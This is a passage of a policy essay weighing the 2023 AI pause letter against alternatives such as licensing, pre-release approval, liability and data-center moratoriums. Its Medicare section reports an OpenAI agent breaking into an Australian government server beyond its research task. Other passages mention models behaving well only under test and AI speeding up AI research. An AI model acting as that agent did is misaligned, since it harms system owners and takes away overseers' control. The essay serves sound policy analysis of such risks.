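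Requiring approval only for applications would be a large concession, because a clinic's chatbot would have to pass a test while the company that built the underlying model might only have to file documents.

A pill also stays the same after approval, whereas anyone with access to a model's parameters can train it further and change how it behaves. Carpenter and Ezell add that doctors have known for decades how drugs damage the liver, so the FDA knows what to check, but nobody has a comparable list of what to look for in AI. Unlike a pill, a model might also learn to behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

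Even so, the history of the FDA is a good argument for a veto. In 1937, a liquid medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people, many of them children, and Congress then required drug makers to prove safety before marketing. The FDA later refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in countries that had allowed it. The agency has less influence once a drug is on sale, because the company no longer has to finish a study before it can sell the drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study which found that the makers of drugs approved in 2008 had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years later.

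The veto could also stop products that cause no obvious harm but don't work. Since 1962, drug makers have had to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. If the same rule applied to AI, a company selling software to judge applicants' honesty from their faces would have to prove that the software works. It probably couldn't, so regulators could block the product without testing its safety.

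A regulator this powerful would attract pressure from the companies it regulates. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. An AI regulator might also have to rent computing power for its tests from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) worries instead that politicians would use a veto to punish companies they disliked. Courts could limit both such abuse and the regulator's powers. Since 2024, American courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so Congress would have to spell out the regulator's powers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that free speech law may protect some models and their output but doesn't rule out licensing.

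In 2026, the American government considered requiring approval before release because it feared cyberattacks. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, as saying in May that models able to create security risks should be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The order Trump signed in June was far weaker. Developers may choose to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before their trusted partners get it, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

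Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill might therefore give critics a government veto over releases while removing California's disclosure law.

### The dispute over licenses

Arvind Narayanan had signed the critics' European brief, but he opposed restricting who may build powerful models. In June 2023, he and Sayash Kapoor, both of Princeton, published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued against licensing proposals like Altman's and saw similar reasoning in the pause letter.

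Their practical objection is that criminals would train models without a license. A government could catch them by monitoring data centers, but training becomes cheaper every year, so it would have to monitor smaller and smaller ones. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. Training Falcon, one of the best openly available language models of the time, took 384 chips and 60 days, which would cost roughly $800,000 at the cheapest rate Kapoor and Narayanan give. They thought a threshold based on computing power would delay this problem by a few years at most.

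They also thought licenses would leave the technology to a few large companies. If every employer screened applicants with the same model, one quirk in it could get a person rejected from every job she applied for. A security flaw would spread just as widely. The license holders could also dismiss their critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

These two objections conflict, since a license that nobody can enforce won't protect the largest companies from competition. Both could still be partly true if honest start-ups obeyed the law and criminals ignored it. Defenders of licensing can also reply that the newest models cost far more to train than Falcon, so only a few companies can afford to train them. They can add that a few years' delay would be valuable if people used it to prepare.

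Requiring approval before release avoids much of the enforcement problem. A regulator can learn that a company is selling a chatbot from the company's advertising, without watching data centers. The regulator would have more trouble with a foreign group that put a model online for anyone to download. The objection that regulation favors large companies still applies, because a start-up may not be able to afford the tests.

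### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative, developed in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), is for society to build resilience, which means being able to limit harm and recover from it. For example, to guard against a terrorist using a model to design a virus, governments should control dangerous materials and equipment. This would also stop a terrorist who had found the instructions in a library.

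They argue that limiting who has powerful AI creates a single point of failure. If a thief copies the model, or someone finds a cheap way to train another, a country that relied on the restriction has no other defense. They also argue that estimates of catastrophic risk vary enormously and have no solid basis. In their view, a democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

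Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that precaution is poorly suited to AI because the risks are hard to know before people use a system. Two years earlier, Narayanan had co-written the essay with Lazar and others that endorsed the precautionary principle. The two positions are compatible if precaution only means preparing for harm, but not if it means keeping a product off the market until its maker proves it safe.

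Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They wrote that controls on nuclear weapons work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, while AI has no such physical bottleneck and rivals catch up within months. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, and they mainly helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they asked where supporters of stronger controls would stop, and whether those supporters would ban downloadable models or restrict researchers' travel.

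Advanced chips are something of a bottleneck because very few factories can make them. Resilience only works if people survive the first disaster and have time to recover, and those who fear extinction doubt that they would. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which calls the resilience advocates' view of AI "deeply wrong", concedes that their policies may be right, because strong defenses matter more if AI is dangerous.

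The critics have a different reason to hesitate about resilience. It puts no costs on AI companies, which Kapoor and Narayanan count as an advantage, but hospitals, schools and taxpayers would then pay for defenses against products that made other people rich. *Zero Trust AI Governance* proposed to end that arrangement. Resilience also does less for a woman whom a biased program has rejected for a job. The employer used the program as its maker intended, so there was no attack for better defenses to stop, but a test before sale might have caught the bias.

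### Moratoriums on new data centers

Concern about present harm has also led to demands for a halt. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups, led by Food & Water Watch, asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centers. They objected to the effects on electricity bills, water use and emissions. The Stochastic Parrots paper had similarly criticized the energy used in training. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium the same month, saying it would give democracy time to catch up. Congress did not impose one, but some states and towns acted themselves.

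On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to pause large data center projects. Governor Kathy Hochul halted new projects that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Maine's legislature had approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that by December, a bill with strict new rules for data centers was on its way to Hochul.

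In September, Texas Governor Greg Abbott announced a data center moratorium while campaigning for re-election. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a scam that he would probably end after the vote, and promised a moratorium of her own. She won, and Texas lifted Abbott's moratorium in November, before she took office, according to *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026).

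Aton (2026) found in *Coming to a county near you* that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction. These measures have so far delayed only 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, equal to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The figure may understate their effect, because some places act before anyone has proposed a project, and a developer may look elsewhere. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that officials use the pauses to write rules on land, water and power.

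A moratorium on building data centers is a poor substitute for a limit on training. It applies based on how much electricity a data center would use rather than what its computers would do, and it doesn't affect existing data centers. A company that can't build in New York can build in Ohio and train the same model there.

A data center just small enough to escape New York's moratorium could also match GPT-4's estimated training compute in about 17 days. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip in 2023, needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, so 50 megawatts could run about 35,000 of them. At 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁴ calculations a day. Outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute are about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations.

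A long national moratorium on new data centers would eventually leave developers short of computing power, forcing them to choose between training new models and serving customers, although more efficient chips would soften the effect. It would also block data centers that had nothing to do with AI. But it would help people whom the pause letter ignored, such as a family living next to a planned data center, which would use electricity and water even if it were used only to run existing models for customers.

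## What a pause would reach that the counterproposals would not, and the reverse

The pause letter would have allowed that data center to be built, because it restricted only the training of AI systems. It would also have left most of the critics' complaints unaddressed. But it would have paused the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which nearly all of the critics' counterproposals allow.

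### The four questions, applied to the pause

The pause would have bound very few organizations. The Future of Life Institute described them as "a very small pool of actors", and in March 2023 only a handful of companies could afford a training run on GPT-4's scale. The institute said it was not asking for a pause on all AI research or on products already on the market, so OpenAI could have kept selling access to GPT-4 and a police department could have kept using facial recognition.

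The trigger was training a system more powerful than GPT-4. If training compute is the measure of power, anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of training text can estimate it:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ calculations. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are about 60 times higher. OpenAI published neither GPT-4's parameter count nor its token count, so a rival that wanted to obey the pause couldn't have known exactly where the limit was. The disclosures about data and architecture that critics demanded could have supplied both numbers.

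The pause would have forbidden every training run above the limit, but enforcement was its weakest part. The institute didn't say who would verify compliance, and a laboratory that broke a voluntary pause would have faced no penalty unless a government intervened.

The extinction statement restricts no one, so it answers none of the four questions. An executive who signed it on 30 May 2023 could have started a larger training run the next day.

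### What six months would have been worth

Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train the largest models grows four to five times a year. Growth over six months is the square root of growth over a year:

**√4 = 2, and √5 ≈ 2.2**

If the compute of the largest model grew 4.5 times a year, a six-month pause would have left that model with about half the compute it would otherwise have had on the same date. Three years after GPT-4, the largest model would have about 43 times GPT-4's compute instead of about 91 times, and companies would reach 91 times half a year later.

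The real delay might have been shorter, because companies could have kept buying chips during the pause and then started a bigger run than they had planned. They could also have kept looking for more efficient methods. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, six months of better methods would have had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 1.7. Companies would still have had that gain during a pause, compared with a factor of about 3.6 from more compute and better methods together without one.

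The letter asked for a pause of at least six months, and a longer one would have mattered more. Over two years, the same rate gives a factor of about 20. How much a delay helps also depends on what people do during it. The Future of Life Institute admitted that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped that a pause would create the political will for them.

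The precedent for the pause was in genetic engineering, where scientists halted some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s and a 1975 conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with safety rules. That is good evidence that a short pause can lead to lasting rules. But much of the DNA research depended on government grants, which officials could withhold from anyone who ignored the rules, whereas the largest AI developers pay for their own research.

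### What happened instead

No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government ordered one. On 10 May 2023, Google said it was training a new model, Gemini. The largest version took more than twice as much compute as GPT-4, by outside estimates. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced xAI in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so a pause might have hurt OpenAI less than it hurt the rivals trying to overtake it.

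Lawmakers have used compute thresholds to impose duties on developers, not to stop training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, about half the usual estimate for GPT-4. Its developer has to assess and reduce the risks, but can keep training. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, and President Trump canceled that order in January 2025. California's law on frontier AI also sets its threshold at 10²⁶. These rules use the Future of Life Institute's trigger, the amount of compute used in training, but impose duties much like those the critics wanted.

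### Five cases

Suppose each proposal were law today, and that the pause covered any training run larger than the largest so far.

| Case | Pause | Disclosure and labels | Liability | Labor protections | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A training run ten times as large | Stops it for six months | Allow it, with records | Allows it | Allow it, unless developers must pay for all the text in advance | Allows it, but may block release |
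| Underpaid moderators | No help; labelers may lose work | May reveal who hired them | Helps those who can prove an injury | Raise pay and limit disturbing work | No help |
| A biased system that decides welfare claims | No effect | May expose the bias | Compensates some victims | No effect | Blocks it until tests show that it is fair |
| The OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal | Stops it only if it was part of a larger training run | No effect | Australia could claim its costs | Could protect an employee who warned Australia | No effect |
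| A model that speeds up AI research inside a company | Delays a larger successor, but the research continues | Little effect before release | No effect until someone is hurt | Could protect an employee who reports a danger | No effect |

The clearest advantage of a pause is that it would stop larger training runs. A developer could satisfy almost every counterproposal and still start such a run immediately. The main exceptions are advance payment for all the training text and the stricter reading of *Zero Trust AI Governance*.

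A pause would do nothing for the people in Nairobi who checked Facebook posts, because their work didn't depend on anyone training a larger model. It could hurt people who label training data. A developer that had to stop a training run might cancel its labeling contracts, and workers can lose their jobs quickly when that happens, as the Kenyan layoffs showed. The pause letter didn't ask companies to keep paying contractors during the pause.

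Welfare provides the clearest example of why the critics thought the pause addressed the wrong problem. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, and the model rated applicants without Dutch nationality as higher risk. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021. Such a model needs a tiny fraction of GPT-4's compute, so no plausible pause would cover it. An approval rule would have required the authority or its supplier to test the model on Dutch and foreign parents before using it. A disclosure rule might also have helped, because a lawyer who saw nationality on the list of risk factors would have known to challenge it.

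### The agent in the Medicare portal

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, for example by searching websites and running programs. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

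According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an OpenAI model reached four Australian government systems that month. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then found a way to make the Medicare server run instructions sent without a password through the public reporting page. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

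OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It didn't tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. Even then, it wrote to an inbox for tips from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later.

OpenAI writes in its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that its models did this "during internal training and evaluation", so most of the counterproposals wouldn't have helped. A requirement for approval before release wouldn't have applied, because OpenAI hadn't released the agent. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a regulator that had tested only the public version would have tested a safer system than the one that broke in.

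A pause in force at the time would have prevented the break-in if the agent did it during the training of a model above the limit, but wouldn't have applied if OpenAI was evaluating a finished model. OpenAI's phrase doesn't make clear which was happening. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have ended long before the incident, so at most it would have delayed it.

Liability is more promising because negligence law doesn't depend on a product's release. Australia could argue that OpenAI was careless to let an agent without the usual safeguards reach other people's servers. If Australia sued in California, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing that the agent had acted autonomously. But the damages would probably cover little more than investigating the breach and repairing the server, which would give a company little financial reason to change.

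A duty to isolate agents during tests would have fitted this case better, as would a deadline for warning the owner of any system they enter. The pause letter and the DAIR statement contain neither. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 policy brief comes closest, since it proposed that national agencies record accidents. An OpenAI employee who had warned Australia in August might also have needed protection from dismissal. California's new whistleblower law probably wouldn't have provided it, because the breach fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. The Australian government plans to introduce its own AI safety law in 2027.

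### A model that never leaves the company

The agent did something obviously wrong, but a company can also use an unreleased model for lawful work with much larger consequences. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the question between August and October 2026. The team reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

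METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the test results, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, unlike much real research. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any speed-up, but METR saw more evidence than it could publish, and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

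Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when internal models are included, and that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the general pace of progress hadn't changed. Rules that begin when a model is released would therefore apply too late, because the company could already have used the model to help design its successor.

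Anthropic sets itself a warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can do little except disagree when a company both sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it.

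The pause would cover only part of this case. Anthropic couldn't train a larger successor, but its existing models could keep working on better methods, since the Future of Life Institute didn't ask companies to stop all research. If that research ran twice as fast as before, a six-month pause could allow up to a year's worth of improvements at the old pace, except those researchers can test only in very large training runs. A model within the compute limit might then be more capable than anything the limit was meant to prevent. A pause today would need a second trigger, such as using AI to automate a large share of AI research.

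Even so, this case supports the Future of Life Institute more than its critics. People who fear a loss of control worry most about AI systems that help build more powerful ones, and most of the counterproposals would let a company use such systems privately. That gap is acceptable to someone who considers the fear baseless, but anyone who takes it seriously needs a rule that applies before release.

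### Attempts to combine the demands

In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, an American youth organization, published a joint letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. They asked American lawmakers to address present harms, such as bias, together with emerging threats. Their remedy included licenses, which Kapoor and Narayanan had argued against four months earlier, so the dispute over how to regulate these harms and threats remained.

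The Future of Life Institute's next major statement was narrower and much stricter than the pause. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's release on 22 October 2025, and the statement has since collected 71,390 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the statement as building on earlier letters, including the extinction statement.

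The requirement of public support resembles a demand critics had made. In 2023, Lazar and colleagues asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted godlike AI, and this ban would last at least until one did. But the ban is harder to apply than a compute limit, because a developer can't be sure before training whether a model will outperform everyone. The statement also doesn't name an enforcer.

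The broadest attempt came in March 2026 with the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). According to Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, a coalition wrote its 33 principles in a series of workshops and approved them in New Orleans. One principle repeats the ban on superintelligence. Many others could have come from the critics:

- Developers and deployers are liable for defects and inadequate safety controls.
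- Companies clearly label AI content that people could mistake for human work.
- People can have their personal data deleted from training sets.
- Chatbots undergo safety tests before release, "like drugs".
- No company gains a monopoly in AI.

The coalition also wanted independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that might be hard to control. This rule could cover both the Medicare agent and Anthropic's internal models, because it would apply before release. Another principle would forbid systems that can improve themselves without human involvement, but it might not cover Anthropic's current research, because people still take part in it.

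The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists endorsers including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. Several people involved in earlier disputes also endorsed it, including Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI's maker after her son's death; Maren Costa, one of the designers Amazon fired; and Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and now runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal.

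None of the four listed Stochastic Parrots authors is among the endorsers, nor are DAIR and the AI Now Institute. The Future of Life Institute doesn't name any of the four among the prominent signers of the superintelligence statement. Their absence doesn't show that they reject every principle, and the organizers may never have asked them. But Bender and Gebru were still attacking talk of extinction in the autumn of 2026, so they would probably object to the ban on superintelligence even if they liked the rule on labels.

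### The labor demands that are missing

Although unions support the declaration, it leaves out most of what the critics wanted for workers. Its preamble condemns a "race to replace" people and calls for broadly shared prosperity. But none of the principles mentions the pay of data workers, the right to bargain over AI, payment for writers and artists, or protection for whistleblowers. The declaration offers nothing specific to a moderator in Nairobi or to a novelist. The right to delete personal data covers facts about the novelist but not her novels.

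The declaration also doesn't ask developers to publish their training data or model architecture. It says only that AI must be "transparent" and that people should be able to find out why a system caused harm and who is responsible.

None of these omissions is necessary, since a legislature could ban superintelligence and set a minimum wage for labelers in the same law. A coalition that includes the American Federation of Teachers, Steve Bannon and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals may find it easier to agree on protecting children than on union rights. Its members committed only to "the spirit" of the principles. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, noted that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they became policy.

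Voters seem willing to support both kinds of demand. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) of 1,004 likely American voters, 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until developers could show that it was safe, 73% wanted developers and deployers to be liable, and 77% wanted labels on AI content. The institute was polling on its own principles, and few people will oppose honesty or safety when a question doesn't mention the drawbacks. The results also don't show which set of demands voters would choose if they had to give one up.

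### Where the demands conflict

The clearest conflict is between publishing how powerful models work and stopping others from copying them. In a recent example, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep back "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If AI research is already moving dangerously fast, this is a good reason for secrecy, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same information would help its competitors.

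METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know they are missing something, but they can't check whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions. A law could let a regulator see everything and decide what to remove, instead of leaving that decision to the company. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. This would inform officials, but it wouldn't let the public check their work.

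Limits on training can also conflict with limits on corporate power. Under the pause proposed in 2023, Google could have tried to match GPT-4 but not to surpass it, so OpenAI would have kept its lead for six months without improving its model. A permanent ban on training above some level would reduce that advantage as others caught up. If licenses also kept small companies out, a government could force the license holders to share their computing power or break up those companies, but it would then be regulating far more than training.

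Timing creates a smaller conflict. The critics wanted rules based on evidence of how systems affect people, which often appears only after release. A ban on superintelligence must come before anyone builds it, so lawmakers would have to rely on forecasts. If they accept forecasts for superintelligence but insist on proof of harm from hiring software, the critics could fairly complain that imaginary victims are getting more protection than real ones. Requiring makers of hiring software to prove it is safe before selling it would remove that inconsistency.
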